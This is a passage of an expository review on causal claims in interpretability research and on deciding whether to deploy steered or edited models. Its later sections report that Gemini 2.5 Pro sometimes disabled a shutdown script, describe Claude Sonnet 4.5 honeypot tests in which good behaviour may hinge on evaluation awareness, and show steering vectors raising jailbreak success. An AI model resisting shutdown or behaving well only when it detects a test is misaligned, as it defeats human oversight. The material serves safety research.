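estimate ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is ±0.03. The formula is valid only if she fixed the number of prompts in advance. Researchers often check results as they come in instead, stop when the picture seems clear, and concentrate on the cases that look interesting. Someone who tests at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

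*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results and whenever she stops. The simplest version spreads the 5% error allowance over all possible stopping points, which widens the interval at 2,000 prompts to ±0.07. A sharper version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each candidate value for the true average. If a candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying his money by twenty, so the researcher can discard any candidate for which he does. This version gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little.

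Asiaee tested both versions on 13 attention heads that earlier research had linked to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. Restoring these heads recovered an estimated 97% of the clean logit difference. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify that the true average was at least 90%, and the simple method needed 1,875. Asiaee limits each recovery to between 0 and 1 before averaging, which is how the example with two pairs of prompts gave 37.5%. Because negative recoveries count as 0, a certified average can hide patches that made things worse.

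The method also allows the researcher to choose later interventions in the light of earlier results. Suppose that her claim is about an average over edits, 90% of them at place P in the network and 10% at place Q. Recovery is 1.0 at P and 0.2 at Q, so the true average is 0.92. If she becomes suspicious of Q and makes half of her edits there, the plain average of her results falls to 0.6. To correct this, she multiplies each result by the edit's share in the claim divided by its share in her sample:

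0.5 × (0.9/0.5) × 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.1/0.5) × 0.2 = 0.92

Asiaee's procedure always draws some edits from the original mix, so no single result can get an enormous weight. Concentrating on likely failures helps find them, but in one test it roughly doubled the number of samples needed to certify a score that was already high.

Searching through many components requires a further correction. If none of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads affected a behaviour, testing each at the 5% level would still make about seven appear to. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 144. Another is to retest whatever the search finds on new cases. Khemais retested an apparent cut-off between ablations the theory predicted well and those it predicted badly. The cut-off seemed clear in the first 14 ablations but disappeared when Khemais added 25 more.

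None of these corrections helps if the researcher has averaged over the wrong interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified replacement, swapping parts of both networks' internal states between images and checking whether their answers still matched. The networks agreed 98% of the time when each part had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both estimates are sound, but they measure agreement under different interventions, and Asiaee notes that no interval can establish whether the simplified network captures the original's causal structure.

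## Checking what an internal experiment establishes

A researcher can read and set every activation in a network, so no hidden variable can confound her experiment. She can measure the effect of a specified edit on a specified prompt directly, without a causal graph or do-calculus. Identification can still be a problem for other causal questions about the network.

Suppose she copies one attention head's activation from "The dog by the gate" into "The dogs by the gate", and the model's next word changes from "are" to "is". The same thing happens with every other pair of prompts she tries. She writes that this head is where the model tracks whether the subject is singular. That claim goes beyond her measurements in three ways.

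1. It names a concept. In all her prompts the subject is also the first noun, so the head may carry the number of the first noun instead. "By the gates, the dog" would separate the two, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular.
2. It implies that there is no other route. Other heads might be able to switch the verb too.
3. It covers prompts she hasn't tried. If the head really carries the number of the first noun, her description will fail on any sentence that begins like "By the gates".

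### Three levels of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, which they take from Pearl. Here is how the levels apply to a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative:

| Level | Question | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activation and the outcome go together? | A simple classifier can tell from layer 12 whether a review is positive, with 92% accuracy |
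| Intervention | Does changing the activation change the outcome, on average? | This edit to layer 12 makes the model label more of these reviews negative |
| Counterfactual | Would the outcome have been different in this particular case? | The model would have labelled this review negative if layer 12 had had that value |

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher level. The classifier could be 92% accurate even if no later layer used the same information, just as gene B's activity correlated with a trait it didn't influence. An average effect across many reviews doesn't show the effect on any one of them.

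### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about models are "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have answered if layer 5 had had the activation it has on "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

1. Infer from what happened the unobserved factors that made this case turn out as it did.
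2. Change the variable in question.
3. Work out the new outcome with those factors held fixed.

On their account, patching carries out only the second step. With a patient, the first step is the obstacle, because nobody knows everything that determined her recovery. But a language model's output depends only on its weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to choose between likely words. The researcher can hold all of these fixed, apart from small rounding differences between runs, and rerun the prompt with the edit. If the model now answers "Rome", she knows it would have given that answer in the original run had the edit been made. Joshi and colleagues' own coding scheme classifies this kind of single-prompt patching as counterfactual evidence.

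So their view is too strong when the claim is about a specified edit. A researcher can rerun the model to see which cases the edit helped and which it harmed, which isn't possible even in a perfect medical trial. If an edit raises a model's score from 50 to 60 correct answers out of 100, she can count how many wrong answers it corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

The view is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether the model would have said "Paris" if it hadn't recognised the Eiffel Tower. Many edits could count as removing the recognition, and they might lead to different answers. The question is vague in the same way as "lower your cholesterol", and rerunning the model doesn't make it more precise.

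The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises a different worry about determinism, that structural causal models require random outside influences and a network's calculations have none. This seems a minor problem for the experiments here, since the choice of prompt can serve as the random outside influence.

### Claims that are stronger than the method

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how interpretability researchers word their findings. They coded 186 claims from 50 papers for the level of evidence that the method could provide and the level that the wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than the method supported. For 76 of these the gap was one level, typically because a paper used patching and then wrote that a component "encodes" something or claimed to have found "the circuit". For the other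 23, the gap was two levels.

The percentage depends heavily on how the coders read particular words. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding under human supervision. When seven language models recoded all the claims from the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and all seven agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Under the instructions, "encodes" counted as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Hedged claims were also coded under these instructions as if they were unhedged.

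The study is therefore reasonable evidence that readers could easily think these papers claim more than their methods support. It isn't evidence that the findings are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it that way.

### What a patching claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in a separate paper also called *Position*, checked whether papers that make causal claims about models state their identification assumptions. They name three such assumptions for patching.

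- Circuit completeness: the components under study account for every route by which the model produces the behaviour.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive.
- Metric sufficiency: the score captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A researcher can report how much a patch changed a score without any of these assumptions. The researcher with the attention head needs circuit completeness to say that the head is the only route, and pathway exclusivity to say that it carries the subject's number in ordinary runs. She needs metric sufficiency to draw a conclusion about grammar from a logit difference. To generalize to other prompts, she also needs an assumption that isn't on the list, namely that they resemble the ones she tested in whatever determines the effect.

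Lin and Liu object to papers that report a good score in place of such assumptions. For example, a set of heads might recover 97% of the clean logit difference. That is a useful result, but a different set might do just as well.

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had selected. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The second audit therefore adds almost no evidence on this point.

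The two coders also often disagreed. Their kappa on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score as a substitute for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit can show how common the problem is. Their case for stating assumptions doesn't really depend on how common it is, though, because a worked example shows what can go wrong when pathway exclusivity fails.

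### A patch that works through an inactive pathway

Researchers often patch only part of an activation, because a concept may correspond to a single direction among thousands of dimensions. Let v be a direction of length one. Patching along v gives

patched = receiver + (donor · v − receiver · v) × v

where donor · v measures how far the donor's activation extends in direction v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from the receiver.

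Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch like this can have exactly the expected effect even if the network normally makes no use of that direction. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, since it is zero for every input. Only h₃ passes the input on to the output.

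With 5 as the donor input and 1 as the receiver, we can patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂.

1. The donor's hidden units are (5, 0, 5) and the receiver's are (1, 0, 1). Along v they measure 5/√2 and 1/√2, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched hidden units are (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

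The network outputs the donor's input, just as it would if we had patched h₃, but h₃ is still 1. The patch worked because v combines h₁, which differs between the two inputs, with h₂, which can affect the output. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone would have left the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. To find the name that isn't repeated, the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, an automatic method, to look for a direction that would make the model give the wrong name when patched from a sentence with the names in the other order. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream just after that layer, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

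| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later on, so there Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't reach three heads known to copy the name.)

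Patching the whole MLP activation brings over everything the layer computed about the order of the names, and it slightly strengthens the right answer. Patching only one direction within it weakens the right answer considerably. So the one-direction patch seems to make the layer do something it doesn't do in ordinary runs. The direction in the residual stream doesn't have this problem, because patching it has a similar effect to patching the whole stream, and removing its disconnected part changes little.

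Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch there can't be evidence that the layer represents their order. This may be their most persuasive result, and other researchers can copy the control.

### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think such directions reflect how a network really spreads information across its units.

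The toy network illustrates their point. We can describe its hidden layer using different axes: the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the perpendicular direction in the same plane, and h₃. Along these axes, the contributions to the output are x, −x and x. The network now appears to carry its input by three routes, two of which cancel, and the patch changes one of those two. With a donor input of 5 and a receiver input of 1, the patched output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. This description is as accurate as the original, in which the contributions are 0, 0 and x.

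Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is artificial in the toy network. They reply that in a real model, the equivalent change of axes would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a pair of routes that cancel each other out.

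Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. The toy network's output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃. The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), so its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject h₃, even though h₃ is the unit that produces the output.

That calculation is right, but the drop occurs because the vector is shorter. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length one would make the drop even larger. In this network, rescaling actually removes it:

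| Direction patched | Output from the full direction | Connected part only | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the dormant direction from h₃ in a network whose output depends on a single direction, because both pass. Without rescaling, the dormant direction does better than h₃. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions. The results from patching the whole MLP and from random weights don't depend on this test.

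Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in GPT-2 too small to matter, since the patch switched only 4.2% of answers. They point out that if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the model's answer doesn't change. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the model favoured the right name much more strongly in these experiments, with an average logit difference of 3.5. A 46.7% fall from 3.5 lowers the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Three components with effects of that size could reverse the answer.

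Their objection to another experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that change a fact the model recalls, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the donor's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The experiment on names, by contrast, used new names, objects and sentence patterns for testing.

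Both sides accept the measured effects but disagree about how to describe the layer. Which description is useful depends on the question. The whole-MLP result matters most for understanding what the unpatched model does, because even if the layer contains two routes that cancel, together they don't push ordinary runs towards the other name.

### Edits outside the normal range

The patched hidden units (3, 2, 1) could never occur in an ordinary run of the toy network, because h₂ is zero for every input. Adding noise, setting an activation to zero or adding a large steering vector (a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to shift its behaviour) can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary runs.

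Suppose a component's value lies between 6 and 10 on all ordinary prompts, and a later neuron affects the output only if this value is above 15. A steering vector that raises the value to 20 will change the output through that neuron. The researcher has correctly measured the effect of her edit, but that effect depends on a response that no ordinary prompt triggers. Trying weaker edits would help her discover this, because the neuron's effect would disappear once the value fell below 15.

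She can also record the component's values on many ordinary prompts and compare them with the edited ones. The comparison has to cover combinations of values as well as each value separately. If two units always have equal values between 1 and 5, a patch that sets one to 1 and the other to 5 keeps each within its usual range but creates a combination that never occurs.

An unusual state doesn't by itself invalidate an experiment. Patching h₃ alone, from 5 into 1, gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but this state does no harm because h₁ has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues say that interchange interventions, their name for patches of this kind, stay within the states that inputs can produce, but that is true of a patch only if it replaces the whole hidden layer. A researcher who finds an unusual state still has to check whether anything later in the network responds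 to what is unusual about it.

### Testing an explanation with causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a whole explanation instead of a single component. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether swapping the activations of those parts between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks the network first computes a + b and then adds c, and she has found a part of the network that seems to hold a + b. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the values in that part with those from a run on 4, 5 and 9. If she is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If that part holds b + c instead, the output should be (5 + 9) + 1 = 15.

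The share of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction is called interchange intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues regard an algorithm that scores 100% as a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the swaps performed. This test is stricter than checking whether an edit changes the output, because each swap has to produce one particular answer. The score can also show how much remains unexplained. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found a direction for name order that scored about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, compared with 4% in that layer's MLP. Each attention head in the layer scored about 0% on its own, and the two heads that earlier research had singled out scored less than 20% together, so the information seems to be spread over many heads.

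A high score doesn't by itself show that an algorithm explains how the network works. If a and c are equal in every test case, the algorithms that begin with a + b and b + c make the same predictions, and both can score 100%. An algorithm can also be too trivial to explain anything. "Return the donor's answer" fits any network that gives an answer, which is why Wu and colleagues object to the experiment on facts. A high score also doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. In the toy network, patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ always produces the donor's input, so the claim that this direction carries x scores 100%, the same as the claim that h₃ does.

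The result also depends on how the researcher matches variables to the network. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, with no limits on this matching, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, a complicated enough matching can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer still contains a, b and c separately, the matching can add a and b, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network computed the sum. Researchers usually avoid this by requiring each variable to correspond to a direction or a small set of directions, but that assumes networks store information this way.

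Other methods show the same lack of uniqueness. The essay also cites Wang and Veitch, who found that the best edits at random places in a model can work as well as edits at the places where a behaviour had supposedly been located. Lin and Liu describe a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. About a third of the features that a large autoencoder found were missing from a smaller one for the same model. So a feature can be useful for changing a model's behaviour without being one of the units the model computes with.

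The essay concludes that choosing variables is unavoidably subjective. It recommends that researchers define each variable in plain language, have people check on examples that the label fits, and publish the labelling procedure along with the code. This is good advice, but the conclusion is a little too pessimistic. "Number of the subject" and "number of the first noun" are both human descriptions, but an experiment using "By the gates, the dog", where the two differ, can still show that one of them is wrong. The experiment can only test descriptions that someone has already thought of.

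### Matching claims to evidence

The following table lists the evidence that each kind of claim requires. A paper that reports only how much an edit changed a score doesn't need to show that the edited component carries a concept.

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Someone can read this information from the component | A classifier that works on new examples, and does better than one trained on shuffled labels |
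| This edit changes the score by this much | Runs with and without the edit, with the replacement value, score and prompts stated, and an interval if the prompts are a sample |
| The model would have answered this prompt differently | A rerun of the same prompt with the edit and the same random numbers |
| The component carries this concept in ordinary runs | Swaps that give the predicted answers, including on prompts where rival concepts predict something else, and checks for dormant pathways, such as patching the whole component and repeating the search with random weights |
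| The component is the only route at its stage of the network | Swaps in both directions, with the output following the component every time and never the rest of the prompt |
| This is the only explanation that fits | A stated set of rival explanations, and tests on which each of them fails |
| The effect holds on other prompts | Tests on prompts that played no part in the search, drawn from the kinds the claim covers, or a defended reason why the differences don't matter |

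## Deciding whether to deploy an edited model

Suppose a company finds a steering vector that makes its model invent fewer answers. Its researchers think the vector represents the model's uncertainty, but they haven't run the tests that would support this claim. They may not need those tests to decide whether to deploy the vector, because testing the edited model measures the effect of the edit they would deploy. A patch that works through a normally inactive pathway, like the one Makelov and colleagues found, is misleading evidence about the unedited model, but it could still be a good edit.

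The company does need to know what else the edit changes, and whether customers would see the same effect as the testers did.

### What the edit is worth

In a test with 1,000 questions, the edit cuts fabricated answers by 7 percentage points. It also loses 2 points of correct answers, so the share of questions on which the model admits that it doesn't know rises by 9 points. The company puts the cost of a fabricated answer at 10 and the cost of losing a correct one at 20, both compared with an honest "I don't know". The net gain per answer is

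0.07 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.3

If customers ask different kinds of questions and the cut in real use is only 3 points, the result is

0.03 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.1

and the company would do better to leave the model alone. It breaks even at a cut of 4 points.

Chance could also account for part of the measured cut. Suppose the edit removed 100 fabrications and introduced 30 new ones. A rough 95% interval for the cut would run from 4.8 to 9.2 points, which is entirely above break-even if we treat the 2-point loss as exact. With only 200 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 2.1 to 11.9 points, and the company couldn't rule out a loss.

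Before shipping the edit, the company should take these steps:

1. Test the whole model with the edit in place, exactly as customers would get it, and score the answers they would read.
2. Use fresh prompts that resemble real use and played no part in finding or tuning the edit.
3. Try several strengths.
4. Look for side effects, especially on behaviour close to the target and when users try to misuse the model.
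5. Compare the edit with retraining the model, changing its prompt and doing nothing.
6. Repeat the tests after any update to the model, its prompt or the edit.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

This list doesn't include finding the component responsible for a behaviour, although that seems the natural way to choose what to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it helps, using GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

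1. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly, such as the country in which a university is located.
2. They located each fact by causal tracing, which is patching with noise added to the subject's name. They patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded the recovery in the right answer's probability.
3. They used ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer instead. They repeated this at nine different layers.
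4. They scored each edit as (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before), where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 95%.

Tracing didn't predict where editing worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

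These two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so once the layer was known, very little variation was left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variation was still unexplained. Tracing did little better even when the goal matched the tracing set-up, with noise added to the subject's name.

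Their suggested explanation is that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact, which can differ from where an engineer can best change it. Tracing can still help with editing, since it had helped earlier researchers find which word's activations to target. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in two models that are now old and small. Still, a company with several candidate edits should test and compare them all, even if a tracing study supports one of them.

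### Which behaviours steering can change

In Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, the comparison is between steering and prompting for 50 behaviours. They built a vector for each behaviour from contrasting examples and added it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour. Here are the averages for four of the five categories:

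| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category was style. Steering worked well there for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

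Bas and Novak conclude that steering can amplify a model's existing dispositions but struggles to supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. That is plausible, but not all their results fit it. When they varied the strength of the vectors, personas peaked higher than personality traits did.

Their more useful finding for deployment is that as they strengthened a vector, the behaviour typically became more pronounced, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. The steered average probably includes strengths well past the peak, so it exaggerates the damage from a well-tuned edit. Bas and Novak also found that they couldn't predict how well a vector would work from how sharply its contrasting examples differed (a correlation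 of −0.05), so a company can't use that statistic instead of running the tests.

For the company with the fabricated answers, the results of trying different strengths and a new prompt might look like this:

| Option | Change in fabricated answers | Change in correct answers | Net gain per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half strength | −6 points | −1 point | 0.4 |
| Full strength | −7 points | −2 points | 0.3 |
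| Double strength | −8 points | −5 points | −0.2 |
| Revised prompt, no edit | −5 points | none | 0.5 |

The company should choose the revised prompt over the edit because it is the best option, even though it removes the fewest fabrications. Shipping the edit would still be better than doing nothing, but doubling its strength is the worst option, despite removing the most fabrications. The company should also retest the revised prompt on new questions, as it should after any search among options.

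### Whether the edit does what its label says

An edit can improve the score a company is watching by changing something other than the behaviour it targets. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, audited vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They measured how far each vector shifted the model's preference between two answers towards the intended one. They compared this with the effect of random directions, scaled so that each disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

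In Qwen3-14B, none of 320 random directions did as well as the real vector, but on average they had 26.5% of its effect. A researcher who wants to attribute the vector's effect to a concept has to account for this, but a company deciding whether to deploy the edited model can largely ignore it, because its customers would get the whole effect whatever the cause.

The company should care more about the rest of the audit. Luo and colleagues built new vectors from one set of factual claims and tested them on 1,024 others in three models. The shift in preference carried over to the new claims only in Qwen3-14B, and accuracy didn't reliably improve in any model.

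They also wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserts a wrong answer and one in which the user asserts the right one. They tested two models on these prompts, with two scores per model. Steering raised all four scores when the user was wrong, and a company trying to reduce sycophancy would naturally report that result. But three of the four scores fell when the user was right. In those three cases, the vector seems to have made the model contradict users more, whether or not they were mistaken.

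When people rated the models' written answers to the same facts, the results were different again. With steering, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, and the raters found no unacceptable loss for users who were right. Qwen3-14B gained less than 2 points, which could easily be chance, although it was the only model to pass on one of the earlier scores. The test used 64 facts and very short answers, so it isn't strong evidence about either model, but it is a good reason to score the text customers will read. An automatic judge also disagreed with the human raters too often to pass the audit's accuracy check. A company that wants a model to grade thousands of answers should first compare the model's grades with people's on a sample.

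### Side effects on safety

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things an edit should leave unchanged: general abilities, behaviour closely related to the target, and that related behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had checked only general abilities, or none of the three.

One of their tests concerned overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They applied five steering methods to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The examples used to build the vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the models would keep refusing such requests.

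Most of the edits made the models more willing to answer harmless requests, with little change in general knowledge, mathematics or fluency. But when harmful requests came with text designed to get around refusals, safety scores fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Scores on plainly worded harmful requests mostly held up, and the largest fall was 10 points, so a company that ran only these usual tests would have missed most of the harm.

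Goyal and Daumé III looked for a reason in one model's activations. Disguised harmful requests produced activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests would also make it more likely to answer disguised ones. They found a similar weakness when steering models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. This worked, but irrelevant and misleading text also affected the steered models more.

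Even a steering vector with no apparent connection to refusals can affect them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards various traits, none chosen for a link to refusal, and measured how often attempts to get around the models' safeguards succeeded. Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

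They traced this to the vectors' directions in activation space. Earlier research had found a direction that largely controls whether a model refuses. Vectors pointing partly against it weakened safety, and vectors pointing partly along it strengthened safety. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the size of the effect under one type of attack. A company can calculate the overlap before running any behavioural tests and treat a vector that points partly against the refusal direction as a warning. A vector that points partly along it is weaker evidence, because the overlap explained almost none of the variation in the smallest model.

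Rare harms can outweigh an improvement in the average answer. Suppose the company rates the harm of a successful misuse of its model at 5,000, on a scale where a fabricated answer rates 10. The gain of 0.3 per answer disappears if the edit leads to 6 more successful misuses per 100,000 answers. A test with 1,000 ordinary questions would almost certainly include no successful misuse. Even if the company tested 50,000 questions and found none, it could only just conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 6 in 100,000. The company therefore has to test misuse directly and then estimate how often its users will attempt it.

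### Repairing a vector

A company that finds such a side effect may be able to remove it and keep the benefit. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, take a steering vector v and delete the part of it that lies along some direction r of length one:

repaired v = v − (r · v) × r

An optimisation finds the r that restores refusals of harmful requests as far as possible under two constraints. The repaired vector must affect the target behaviour in nearly the same way as the original, and it must not make the model refuse harmless requests more often.

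They tested this on three models and three behaviours. The original vectors raised the average success rate of attacks by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points. Deleting the known refusal direction from the vectors undid only 1 to 8 points of that increase. The learned repair brought the average below the unsteered level in two models and to within a point of it in the third. The attacks included some types that the optimisation had not used, so the repair is less likely to work only against familiar ones.

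This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the three behaviours because steering changes them reliably, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. In the third model, the most successful type of attack still worked slightly more often than it did without steering. A repaired vector is a new edit, so the company has to repeat its own tests before relying on it.

### How much understanding the decision needs

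*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) makes the wider argument for judging edits by their results. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and now recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. They comment that "partial understanding sufficed" in their leading example, where a steering vector exposed bad behaviour during a pre-release test.

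*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. A company could therefore have fixed this behaviour by changing the prompt, without editing the model's activations.

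The Google DeepMind team also has evidence that a more interpretable method doesn't necessarily work better in new conditions. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data because people could interpret them, but it reports that the classifiers generally didn't.

Success on a proxy task has to carry over to the real goal, and the proxy can't show whether it does. The pragmatists accept this danger. They warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real strategic deception, and they advise researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about. But researchers who follow this advice still need a way to recognise when the two have already diverged. That can easily happen, as it did with the overrefusal edits, which passed the usual tests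 but failed when conditions changed.

A forum essay, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes the stronger complaint that measuring both understanding and results doesn't work, because pursuing results crowds out understanding. That may be a reasonable worry about how a research field spends its time, but it applies less to a company judging one edit, because the company wants better answers for its customers and can measure whether it gets them.

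The pragmatists are mostly right about the intended effect of a deployed edit. The company can measure that effect in real use by giving the edited model to a small random share of customers and comparing the answers they get with everyone else's. This would show whether the edit cuts fabrications by 7 points or 3, without anyone having to explain how the vector works.

A small rollout would be a poor way to learn about rare or deliberate misuse, however, and evidence that the results carry over is much harder to get for such misuse. Some understanding of the model can help the company choose which tests to run. Knowing about the refusal direction, for example, would lead it to check the safety effects of a vector that seems unrelated to safety. But the explanation doesn't have to be complete, and the learned repair worked better than the one based on the known refusal direction.

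Results also have to carry over from one version of the model to the next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, but an update can change the activations the company adds it to, or how later layers process the sum. The same vector could then have a weaker effect or a new side effect. The company should keep its test prompts private, rerun them before releasing each update, and be ready to release the new version without the edit if the gain has fallen below zero.

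## Deciding whether to release a model on evidence from its internals

Before releasing a model, developers have edited its internals to suppress its evaluation awareness (its recognition that it is being tested) and see whether it still behaves well. A small rollout can't settle how to interpret the result of such a diagnostic edit, because customers will use only the unedited model.

### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

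The AI company Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind before it released the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It published the results in the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the model. The tests included 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model the chance to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model works for a company whose emails show that a compliance scan is about to uncover the model's own misconduct. A maintenance window lets the model delete the incriminating files without leaving a record.

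Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on any of the 100 prompts. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour could have depended on recognising the test. The researchers investigated this in four steps.

1. They chose 14 directions in activation space that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.
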